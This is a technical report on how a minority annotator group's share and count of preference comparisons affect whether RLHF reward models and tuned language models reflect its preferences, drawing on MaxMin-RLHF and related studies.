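# How much preference data a minority annotator group needs to be represented

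## Preference comparisons, annotator groups and what it means to be represented

Companies that build language models tune them partly on human choices between answers. In each comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. A reward model learns from many comparisons to score any answer, and further training steers the language model towards answers with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits a population that broadly agrees, but when people disagree and one group supplies only a small share of the comparisons, the tuned model can end up following only the larger group.

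Suppose a developer trains one reward model on 1,000 comparisons, each between a short answer and a warm, chatty one. Fifty comparisons come from people who want short answers and always pick them, and the other 950 come from people who always pick the warm answer. The learned reward will do very little for the first group. The model has no information about who made each choice, so it has to rank one kind of answer above the other, and it will rank warm answers higher because they were picked more often. Another 99,000 comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't change that ranking. A separate reward model trained only on the first group's 50 comparisons would at least rank short answers higher, though 50 may be too few to train it well.

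### From comparisons to a tuned model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers, annotators compare them, and a reward model $r$ learns from the results. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

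$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the fine-tuned model from the first step. The second term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets its price.

The middle step needs an assumption that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

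$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance of either choice, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood

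$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big),$$

with $y_i^{+}$ the preferred answer and $y_i^{-}$ the rejected one. If the model puts the right answer ahead by 3, that comparison adds 0.05 to the sum; if it puts the wrong one ahead by 3, the comparison adds 3.05. In the opening case the 50 dissenting choices therefore stop the gap in favour of warmth from growing beyond about 2.9, but they cannot reverse it. The dataset's size $N$ only divides the sum, so a dataset a hundred times larger with the same proportions has the same best gap.

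Training a reward model on preference comparisons is logistic regression on differences between rewards, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore changes no predicted choice, so a raw score doesn't measure how satisfied anyone is. The textbook accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration, and the behavior of the tuned model.

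### Share and count

In this report, an annotator group is a set of people whose preferences between answers are similar to one another's and different from other people's. People who share a demographic label may or may not form such a group. Chakraborty and colleagues treat group membership as hidden. They measure the difference between two groups by the total variation distance between their preference distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, instead assume that the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to.

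A group's share is the fraction of all comparisons that it supplied, and its count is the number it supplied. The 50 choices in the example above are a share of 5 per cent and a count of 50. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, a 5 per cent share would be a count of 5,000, while a count of 50 would be a share of 0.05 per cent. Fifty comparisons could come from 50 annotators or from one, so neither figure shows how many people supplied them.

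Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, kept the two quantities apart in their study of ordinary prediction tasks. They model the error on group $g$ as

$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the group's count, $n$ the size of the whole dataset and $\delta_g$ a floor that no amount of data removes. The middle term lets other groups' data help. If each group has a model of its own, trained only on its own data, that term vanishes and the error depends on the count alone. The formula carries over to preferences only with care. At a constant share, both $n_g$ and $n$ grow with the dataset and the error falls towards its floor, which is reassuring if the floor is low. In a pooled reward, one model fitted to everybody's comparisons, a group that wants the opposite of what most annotators want has a high floor, and the share is what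 sets it.

Strength of preference matters too. Suppose the 950 warm-leaning choices had been nearly random, with 52 per cent for warmth and 48 per cent against. Then only 0.95 × 0.52, or 49.4 per cent, of all choices would favour warmth, and the pooled reward would follow the 5 per cent minority's preference. The rule that a group's share of the data decides the outcome holds when the majority's preference is as strong as the minority's.

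Many experiments cannot separate the effect of a group's share of the data from the effect of its number of examples, because they fix the size of the dataset and vary its composition. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned image and text classifiers on eleven versions of each dataset, moving one subgroup from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Some subgroups gained nothing. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients with or without old patients in its fine-tuning data, whereas a skin-lesion model lost almost 10 per cent in accuracy on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them. This design suits the paper's question of how to divide a fixed budget, but it leaves open whether a subgroup gained because its proportion rose or because the model was trained on more of its examples. The curves do not settle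 this either, because when Alloula and colleagues tried to fit power laws like the one above, small changes in the data shifted the fits considerably.

*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for estimating a subpopulation's true opinions from annotations that include some spam. It tests the method on synthetic data, varying both the minority's share of annotators (10 to 50 per cent) and the number of annotators per item (3 to 15). The smaller the minority, the more annotations per item the method needs. This is partly because, with random assignment from a large pool, a 10 per cent minority is missing from about 73 per cent of items with three annotators and about 21 per cent of items with fifteen. More data at the same share does help here, because the method estimates the minority's opinion separately instead of averaging it with the majority's.

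### What "represented" can mean

Recruiting the right people does not guarantee that the trained model will reflect their preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a diverse pool of annotators, who differ widely in relevant ways, from a representative one, and warns that reward models may fail to reflect either. A pool that mirrors a population with a 5 per cent minority gives that minority a 5 per cent share, which is the situation of the 50. How bad this is depends on the annotators' role. If they merely stand in for the designers' own judgement, the paper argues, complaints about representation are misplaced. If they hold some authority of their own, like a miniature legislature, representation bears directly on fairness.

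An annotator group can be "represented" in a reward model or a tuned language model in at least three senses, and it can be represented in one sense but not the others.

**The pooled reward predicts the group's choices better than chance.** The test is accuracy on the group's own held-out comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines accuracy as the probability that the learned reward and the true one put a test pair in the same order. Average accuracy across all annotators can hide failure on a minority. In the opening case, the pooled reward is right on 95 per cent of all choices but on none of the minority's 50. Agreement between groups can also inflate the minority's score. If short-answer people and warm-answer people would choose alike on 70 per cent of prompts, say because one answer is simply wrong, then a reward that follows the majority on every remaining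 pair still scores 70 per cent on the minority. The minority has then been absorbed into the majority, which shows only on the pairs where the groups disagree. Perfect accuracy is out of reach in any case, since even the true reward predicts just 73 per cent of choices where the true score gap is 1.

It is also hard to test how well a model predicts a small group's preferences. Accuracy measured on 50 held-out comparisons has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so an observed accuracy of 57 per cent is barely distinguishable from chance. The developer also can't use those 50 comparisons for training.

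**The group's own reward model is accurate.** The majority's choices no longer pull the scores away from the group's preferences, so the remaining error comes from noise and thin coverage. One can test the model on held-out comparisons, as before, but theorists usually measure how far its fitted parameters are from the true ones. Training can also use data from outside the group. *PAFO* (2026) first trains on the mixed data, treats the result as a model of the majority, and then continues training it on the minority's comparisons. This requires labels that say who belongs to the minority.

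**The tuned language model gives answers that the group likes.** The usual test is a win rate, which is how often a judge applying the group's preferences picks the tuned model's answer over a reference model's. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and the untuned Tulu2-7B as the reference.

A fitted reward can be accurate on the comparison data and still lead to bad answers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, constructed a case with four possible answers in which the fitted reward converges on the data, but a policy that always takes the top-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every dataset size above one. This happens because answers that the comparisons rarely cover can score too high by chance. A pessimistic policy, which lowers answers' scores in proportion to the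 uncertainty about them, avoids the failure, and its loss shrinks as the data grow. The problem probably affects small groups most, because their comparisons leave the most answers uncovered.

Even when the rewards for both groups are accurate, a developer still has to decide what a single language model should do when they conflict. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51 per cent of users prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49 per cent of users unhappy all the time, while sampling answers in proportion to their support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A developer who wants one model for everyone can use a max-min objective, which trains the model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest, even if that group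 is not the smallest.

### How to read a sample-complexity bound

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to keep the error within a given bound with a given probability. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of algorithms that choose which pair to compare next, defines it as the number of comparisons the learner requests before it stops, when it must return a correct answer with probability at least $1-\delta$. In RLHF, the comparisons usually come from a fixed dataset, so sample complexity is how large that dataset must be.

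An upper bound gives a number of comparisons that is enough for one particular procedure to reach a stated error. A lower bound applies to all procedures, and with fewer comparisons than it gives, none can reach that error on every problem of the kind considered. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which studies annotators who do not deliberate fully, notes that its lower bounds hold for every procedure because the limit lies in the labels, so a better estimator would not remove it. When the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, that rate is right for the hardest problems, though easier ones may need fewer comparisons.

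The result that recurs most often in this literature is an upper bound from Zhu and colleagues. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer, and fit the weights to $n$ comparisons. Then, in its simplest form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true score gaps over the pairs in the dataset. It excludes pairs unlike those in the dataset, so it can be small even when the answers are bad. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ on the reward that a policy loses, which their pessimistic policy matches up to a constant factor.

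Solving for $n$ gives $C^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\text{error}^2$. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many. Greater confidence takes few extra comparisons. With 768 features, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence raises $n$ by about 0.2 per cent. These ratios are the same for any value of $C$.

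The number of comparisons does depend on $C$, and the theorem asserts only that some such constant exists. With 768 features, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 77,100 comparisons if $C$ is 1, about 694,000 if it is 3 and about 8,600 if it is one third. In this simple form, part of $C$ is a known quantity that depends on the maximum size of the scores. Raising that maximum from 1 to 3 multiplies the required $n$ by about 19. Even a bound with no unknown constant may not produce a usable figure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that $M$ comparisons can raise the tuned model's reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. This bound depends on $p$, the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, which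 the paper calls a stylised measure.

The formulas are still useful for comparing dataset sizes. Mukherjee and colleagues apply the bound of Zhu and colleagues to each group separately, with the group's count in place of $n$. If the short-answer group goes from 50 comparisons to 5,000, the guarantee on its reward becomes ten times tighter, regardless of how many comparisons other people supply. The tuned model's answers improve much less. In the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model instead of people, the gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$ as long as the permitted divergence did not limit it. They did not test a single group, but if the same relationship held for one, going from 50 comparisons to 5,000 would increase the gain by a factor of roughly 1.5. Neither formula can be used to determine whether 50 comparisons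 were too few to begin with. That requires training on growing portions of the group's comparisons and measuring the held-out accuracy.

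## One reward model for two groups: the MaxMin-RLHF experiments

A pooled reward model is trained without a record of who made each choice, so it can learn only how often annotators overall picked each answer in a pair. That frequency is the average of the groups' frequencies, weighted by each group's share of the data.

Take one prompt with two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. A minority supplies a share $s$ of the comparisons on this pair and picks $y_1$ with probability $p_{\text{min}}$. The majority supplies the rest and picks $y_1$ with probability $p_{\text{maj}}$. Over many comparisons, the fraction in favour of $y_1$ is

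$$p = s\,p_{\text{min}} + (1-s)\,p_{\text{maj}}.$$

If the reward model predicts $y_1$ with probability $q$, its average loss on the pair is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=p$. The best-fitting reward for $y_1$ minus that for $y_2$ is therefore $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is negative if $p$ is below one half. Chakraborty and colleagues prove the same result for any number of groups.

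The share in this formula is the group's share of the comparisons on that kind of pair, which can differ from its share of the whole dataset. Because a reward model takes the prompt as input, it can reflect different groups' preferences on different topics. If dairy farmers supply 5 per cent of all comparisons but 80 per cent of those on prompts about milking, a pooled reward model can match the farmers' preferences on milking and everyone else's on the rest. Problems arise when both groups judge the same kind of prompt but prefer different responses.

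### The share at which the minority's answer wins

Suppose the minority prefers $y_1$ and the majority $y_2$. Let $a$ be how far the minority's probability of picking its own answer lies above one half, and $b$ the same for the majority. Then

$$p = \tfrac12 + s\,a - (1-s)\,b,$$

and the pooled reward ranks the minority's answer higher exactly when

$$s > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If both groups are equally consistent, $a=b$ and the minority needs more than half of the comparisons, so it would no longer be a minority. If the minority picks its answer 95 per cent of the time and the majority only 60 per cent, then $a=0.45$, $b=0.10$ and the threshold is about 18 per cent of the comparisons.

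If the majority is indifferent, $b=0$ and a minority of any size can determine the ranking, given enough data. The pooled frequency is then $\tfrac12+sa$, and the observed frequency over $n$ comparisons has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The minority's signal reaches two standard errors when $n$ is about $1/(sa)^2$, at which point the ranking would still come out wrong about one time in forty. A minority that is 95 per cent sure needs about 120 comparisons on that contrast to reach this level at a 20 per cent share, and about 2,000 at 5 per cent.

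The minority supplies about 25 of those 120 comparisons and about 100 of the 2,000, so a smaller share also raises the number of comparisons the group has to provide. By the same criterion, about five of its comparisons would be enough if they weren't mixed with other annotators' random choices.

Both $a$ and $b$ measure how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant that helps American high-school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but some low-income users can't work out how to afford college without it. If everyone chooses consistently, both groups' preferences count the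 same per person, so the majority prevails and the pooled reward favours answers that leave out the grant.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators with stronger preferences choose more consistently, but this effect soon levels off. Suppose the majority's reward gap on a pair is 1, so it picks its preferred answer 73 per cent of the time. A minority with an opposing gap of 3 must supply 34 per cent of the data for the reward model to favour its answer. If the minority's gap doubles to 6, it still needs 32 per cent. If the rewards themselves were averaged, the thresholds would be 25 and 14 per cent.

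Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons that don't identify the annotators, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a construction in which the comparisons look exactly as they would if every annotator were indifferent, although one answer has the highest expected reward. It is also not obvious that a developer should want to rank answers by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

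### Three or more answers

The threshold above is exact for two answers considered alone. With more answers, a single set of scores has to fit all the pairs at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled reward then ranks answers by Borda count, as an old voting rule does. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another answer drawn at random.

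This can help or hurt a minority. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C in that order, the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A beats B in 60 per cent of their comparisons. But averaged over both opponents, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent, because everyone prefers B to C. The pooled reward therefore ranks B, the minority's favourite, first. The minority's threshold here is one third instead of one half, and with eight answers like C it would be a tenth.

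The difference comes from the order of the answers that are nobody's first choice. If the minority had ranked A second, it would have needed more than half of the comparisons, as before. A group that really ranks A second therefore gains by pretending to rank it last, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is known for rewarding this kind of misreporting.

Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and annotators who compare every pair of answers equally often. Real datasets rarely meet the last condition, because a language model writes the candidate answers and annotators compare only a few of them with each other. If annotators mostly compare A with B, the threshold moves back towards one half.

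### From a small lead to a one-sided model

The reinforcement learning step determines whether a group outvoted in the reward also disappears from the model's answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups whose shares lie just above and just below one half. Without a KL penalty, the tuned model gives the larger group's answer every time, however small its majority.

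The penalty softens this, and one can work out by how much. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the two answers were equally likely before tuning, then afterwards

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$, the model gives each answer in proportion to its support. An answer with 49 per cent support appears 40 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and less than 2 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.01$. An answer with 20 per cent support appears about one time in a million at $\beta=0.1$. Raising $\beta$ to protect the minority also loses most of what tuning achieves on prompts where everybody agrees.

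### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues built a theorem on the averaging result in 2024. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between two values of that group's own penalised objective: the value reached by a model tuned on the group's true reward, and the value reached by the model tuned on the pooled one. For a group $u$ with share $\eta(u)$, they state that

$$\text{alignment gap} \;\ge\; c\,(1-\eta(u))\,\epsilon, \qquad\text{with}\qquad c=\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,D^2 L_\pi\,\beta^2}.$$

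Here $D$ bounds the size of the features the reward is built from, $\lambda_\psi$ measures how well those features cover the possible directions, and $L_\pi$ depends on the smallest probability the policy gives any answer. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their preferences.

The proof has three steps. First, the pooled preference distribution lies at a distance of $(1-\eta(u))\,\epsilon$ from the group's own, which for two groups follows directly from the averaging formula. Second, choice probabilities change at a limited rate as the reward's weights change, so the pooled weights lie at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))/4D$ from the group's weights. Third, the penalised objective curves downwards around its best policy, so a policy built on the wrong weights scores below that best policy.

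The last line of the published proof seems to omit a square. The loss grows with the squared distance between the weights, but the formula uses the unsquared distance. With the square restored, the bound would depend on $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$, which is smaller but still positive, so the conclusion holds.

The impossibility theorem doesn't give developers a minimum share for a group. Its proof assumes infinite data, so it doesn't address how much data a group needs. The bound is positive at every share below 100 per cent, and with two groups it applies to the majority as well, because the majority doesn't get its ideal model either. The factor $1-\eta(u)$ falls smoothly from 0.95 at a 5 per cent share to 0.50 at a 50 per cent share, whereas the ranking of two answers flips at $b/(a+b)$.

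With three or more groups, the theorem also leaves some groups uncovered. It applies to a group $u$ only if some other group is further from $u$ than from any of the remaining groups. Annotators who like medium-length answers can fail this condition if one other group wants short answers and another wants long ones. The theorem then implies nothing about them, even if they are few.

### Four mixtures of simulated annotators

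The same paper contains the experiment that later work cites most often on what happens to small groups. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated the annotators by instructing GPT-4 to prefer answers "easily understood by an elementary school student" for one group, and answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow for the other. They then trained one reward model, based on Tulu2-7B, on mixtures with different ratios of users from the two groups, and tested it on each group separately.

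They also tuned Tulu2-7B on the pooled rewards and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the untuned model's, for this pair of groups and two others. In one of the other pairs, the majority wanted concise answers and the minority wanted very informative ones. In the other, the majority wanted friendly and funny answers and the minority wanted unfriendly ones. The shares below assume that every user supplied the same number of comparisons.

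| Majority to minority | Minority share | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Minority win rate: PhD-level | Minority win rate: informative | Minority win rate: unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.668 | 0.704 | 51.97% | 54.00% | 52.62% |
| 2:1 | 33% | 0.728 | 0.488 | 44.00% | 51.72% | 48.89% |
| 6:1 | 14% | 0.724 | 0.452 | 48.00% | 49.40% | 46.67% |
| 10:1 | 9% | 0.716 | 0.420 | 45.08% | 45.98% | 45.00% |

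The minority's accuracy fell by nearly 22 percentage points between 1:1 and 2:1, and by only another 7 between 2:1 and 10:1. This is roughly what the threshold formula predicts for two equally consistent groups, where the minority loses out as soon as its share of the data drops below half. The experiments included no mixture between 1:1 and 2:1, so the threshold could be anywhere between a third and a half.

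The accuracies are all multiples of 0.004, which would be consistent with a test set of 250 comparisons per group and a standard error of about 3 points. If so, the first drop is far too large to be chance, and 0.420 is more than two standard errors below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The drops from 0.488 to 0.452 and from 0.452 to 0.420 would each be small enough to be chance. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report how many comparisons each mixture contained, so the number of minority comparisons may have fallen along with the minority's share.

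If two groups disagreed on every pair, no single ranking could average more than 0.5 accuracy across the two, but the average at a 1:1 ratio was 0.686. If both groups judged the same test pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37 per cent of them. The reward model's accuracy on the disputed pairs is therefore probably well below 0.420.

A developer could easily miss the model's poor accuracy for the minority. The total accuracy that Chakraborty and colleagues report falls from 0.686 to 0.568 because it weights the two groups equally. Most developers would test on held-out data with the same mixture as the training data. With that weighting, total accuracy is 0.686 at 1:1, 0.648 at 2:1, 0.685 at 6:1 and 0.689 at 10:1, so the model that is least accurate for the minority has the highest overall score.

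The win rates are much weaker evidence. Each rests on 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, and the minority's win rate falls by only 7 to 8 points from 1:1 to 10:1 in each pair of groups. Two of the minorities' rates fall at every step, but the rate for the minority that wanted PhD-level answers is lower at 2:1 than at 6:1. A real effect is still likely, because all three minorities end up around 45 per cent while the majorities' win rates stay between 52 and 58 per cent throughout. But 45 per cent can't be distinguished from 50 with this many prompts, so it would be rash to conclude that tuning made the model worse for the minority than no tuning.

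Chakraborty and colleagues' own method sorts annotators into clusters, fits a reward model to each cluster and trains with the max-min objective. It scored between 55 and 60 per cent with all three minorities. The simulated groups followed one-line instructions, and human groups are likely to be less consistent and overlap more.

### A test that the share does not explain

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a smaller test with GPT-2 on film reviews. The majority, with 80 per cent of the comparisons, preferred whichever text a sentiment classifier rated more positive. The minority, with 20 per cent, preferred the shorter text. After ordinary RLHF on the pooled data, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the max-min version wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

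The paper presents this as a confirmation of the theorem, but the result is hard to explain by group shares alone. The majority hardly cared about length, and the minority hardly cared about sentiment. When the majority is indifferent to length, the threshold is zero, so the pooled reward should have favoured short texts at least a little.

One explanation is that the reward model favoured shorter text too weakly to have much effect. On pairs that differ only in length, 60 per cent of all choices would favour the shorter text (all of the minority's and half of the majority's), making its reward 0.41 higher. On pairs that differ only in sentiment, 90 per cent would favour the positive text, making its reward 2.2 higher. Because the reward difference for sentiment is five times as large, most of the drift that the KL penalty permits during reinforcement learning would be towards positive text.

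The majority may also not have been quite indifferent to length. If positive reviews tend to be longer, the majority would have picked longer texts without meaning to, and doing so 62.5 per cent of the time would have cancelled the minority's votes for shorter ones. The published plots don't show which of these happened, but in either case a group's preference can lose even when the majority doesn't oppose it.

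### Share sweeps since 2024

GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B are old models. A stronger model would probably fit the average more closely, but it still could not identify who made each choice. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied a human minority's share of the data for one pooled reward and measured the result for that minority. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the minority's share on film reviews, but they did so to compare two methods that give each group its own reward.

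Part of the reason is that such an experiment needs data showing who made each comparison. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpful and harmless answers comes from only about 115 annotators and doesn't identify which of them judged each sample. Simulations don't have this problem, but they often fix each group's share. For instance, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses 60 simulated raters in three equal groups.

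The closest experiment to a sweep on a newer language model comes from research on labelling errors. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, reversed a random fraction of preference labels and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and two related methods. They treat the reversed labels as mistakes. But when the training data doesn't identify annotators, 20 per cent random reversals are indistinguishable from a 20 per cent minority that wants the opposite on every pair and whose members judge randomly assigned pairs.

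Read this way, their theorem describes the equal-strength case with finite data. For well-separated preferences, the model's error on the majority's choices stays near zero until the reversed fraction comes within a margin of one half. That margin shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ for $N$ comparisons, so it narrows by a factor of about eight between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons. When the error is near zero for the majority, it is near 100 per cent for people who want the reverse. If the minority's share stays fixed below one half, more data therefore makes the model more certain to get the minority's preferences wrong. When preferences are less clearly separated, the majority's error rises at lower fractions.

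*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) reports a similar test on image generators, in which two versions of Stable Diffusion were tuned with 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the preference labels reversed. For the older version, the average score from an automatic judge of images fell from 0.05 to 0.00 to −0.05. The judge reflects general taste, so the images got worse by the majority's standards. The test didn't measure whether a real minority who supplied 30 per cent of the labels would have liked the images any better.

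Longer training doesn't help the minority either. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) measured the reward margins of GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B during DPO. The reward margin is the score of the answer a group chose minus the score of the one it rejected. The majority's margins rose as training continued, while the minority's were negative and kept falling. In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), a pooled reward model based on LLaMA-2-7B also failed to capture the preferences of one user, whose choices matched the majority vote only a third of the time.

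The closest thing to a sweep on human comparisons tests three proportions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset, in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. These are two standards rather than two groups of people, but combining them in one reward model raises the same problem. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then checked how often each scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt (one written to trick a model into misbehaving) above a safe one. The rate was 52.4 per cent with no harmlessness data, 25.1 per cent when harmlessness data made up half the training set, and 3.7 per cent when it made up all of it. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 72.6 to 68.2 to 49.5 per cent.

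When the two groups had equal shares of the data, neither standard overrode the other, and helpfulness lost only about 4 points. The prompts probably explain much of this, since requests for help with homework and with a burglary look different, and the model can apply a different standard to each. The combined model also had twice as much data as the other two, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of each group's share from the effect of the amount of data.

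Work with real groups of people has so far trained a separate model on each group's data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and tuned separate models on equal amounts of data from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The resulting models differed by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness, so which group supplies the ratings does affect the model.

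In another of their experiments, models trained on every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than models trained on the majority vote for each item. Majority voting exaggerates the larger side's lead. If 20 per cent of raters want one answer and three random raters vote on each item, that answer wins on only about 10 per cent of items.

Agreement within these groups was low. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These demographic labels are poor markers of annotator groups in the sense used here, and the preferences that do separate such groups may be weak. Weaker preferences raise the counts worked out earlier. Against an indifferent majority, a minority with a 5 per cent share needs about 2,000 comparisons in the pool if it picks its preferred answer 95 per cent of the time, and about 40,000 if it picks that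 answer only 60 per cent of the time.

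## Finding a group that nobody has labelled

Demographic labels don't reliably show who shares a preference, so a developer who wants to give a minority its own reward model usually has to find its members first. The comparisons can help if the dataset includes annotator IDs, which link all the comparisons one person made. Someone who wants short answers, for example, will tend to keep choosing them, and the IDs make that pattern visible.

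### Sorting people and fitting rewards in turn

The task is circular. Sorting people requires a reward model for each group, and fitting those models requires knowing who is in which group. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method from the 1970s, starts from a guess and alternates between the two. In the version that Chakraborty and colleagues use, the developer chooses the number of groups, starts with that many reward models $r_u$, and repeats two steps:

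1. Assign each annotator $h$ to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable:
$$u(h)=\arg\max_u \prod_{i\,\in\,\text{choices of }h}\sigma\big(r_u(x_i,y_i^{+})-r_u(x_i,y_i^{-})\big).$$
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

Suppose one model scores short answers 1 point higher than warm ones, and the other scores warm answers 1 point higher. If an annotator picks the short answer in eight of ten comparisons, those choices are $e^{6}$, or about 400, times more probable under the first model, so the annotator is assigned to it.

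Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a softer version. They give annotator $i$ a probability of belonging to each group $k$,

$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of } i)}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j \text{ of } i)},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of the fraction of annotators in group $k$. Every annotator then counts towards every group's model, with weight $\gamma_{i,k}$. They also skip the reward models and tune one language model per group with DPO.

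If all the models start out identical, every annotator fits each of them equally well, so the models all train on the same data and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a rough grouping by K-means, a simple clustering method, but warn that EM can still settle on a poor solution.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their version on the same three pairs of simulated groups as in their other experiments, with 30 training users in each group. After the fourth round, EM had placed all 60 users in each pair correctly. But the groups were the same size, and the researchers had set the number of reward models to the true number of groups. They varied the groups' relative sizes only for the pooled reward, so the experiments don't show whether EM would have found six dissenters among the 60.

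### How many comparisons it takes to place one person

Suppose two groups disagree on certain pairs, and each person independently picks their own group's answer on each such pair with probability $p$. Suppose also that both reward models are already correct. Sorting a person into a group then means counting which group's answers they chose more often, and it goes wrong only if at least half of their $n$ choices went against their own group.

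To bound the chance of that, let $W$ be the number of choices against the person's own group and take the quantity $\big(\tfrac{p}{1-p}\big)^{W-n/2}$, which is at least 1 whenever the sorting goes wrong. Each choice multiplies it by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ with probability $p$, and by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ with probability $1-p$. The average factor is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Since a positive quantity reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its mean,

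$$P(\text{misplaced})\;\le\;\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^{n}.$$

For an error of 1 per cent, this gives about 226 disputed pairs at $p=0.6$, 53 at $p=0.7$ and 9 at $p=0.9$. The bound overstates the number of pairs needed. Summing the binomial probabilities exactly gives 31 at $p=0.7$ and 5 at $p=0.9$.

Only pairs on which the groups disagree help to tell them apart. If the groups agree on 70 per cent of prompts, getting 53 such pairs takes about 177 comparisons, and getting 9 takes about 30. In practice, the same comparisons must also train the reward models, which adds error, and separate bounds cover that case.

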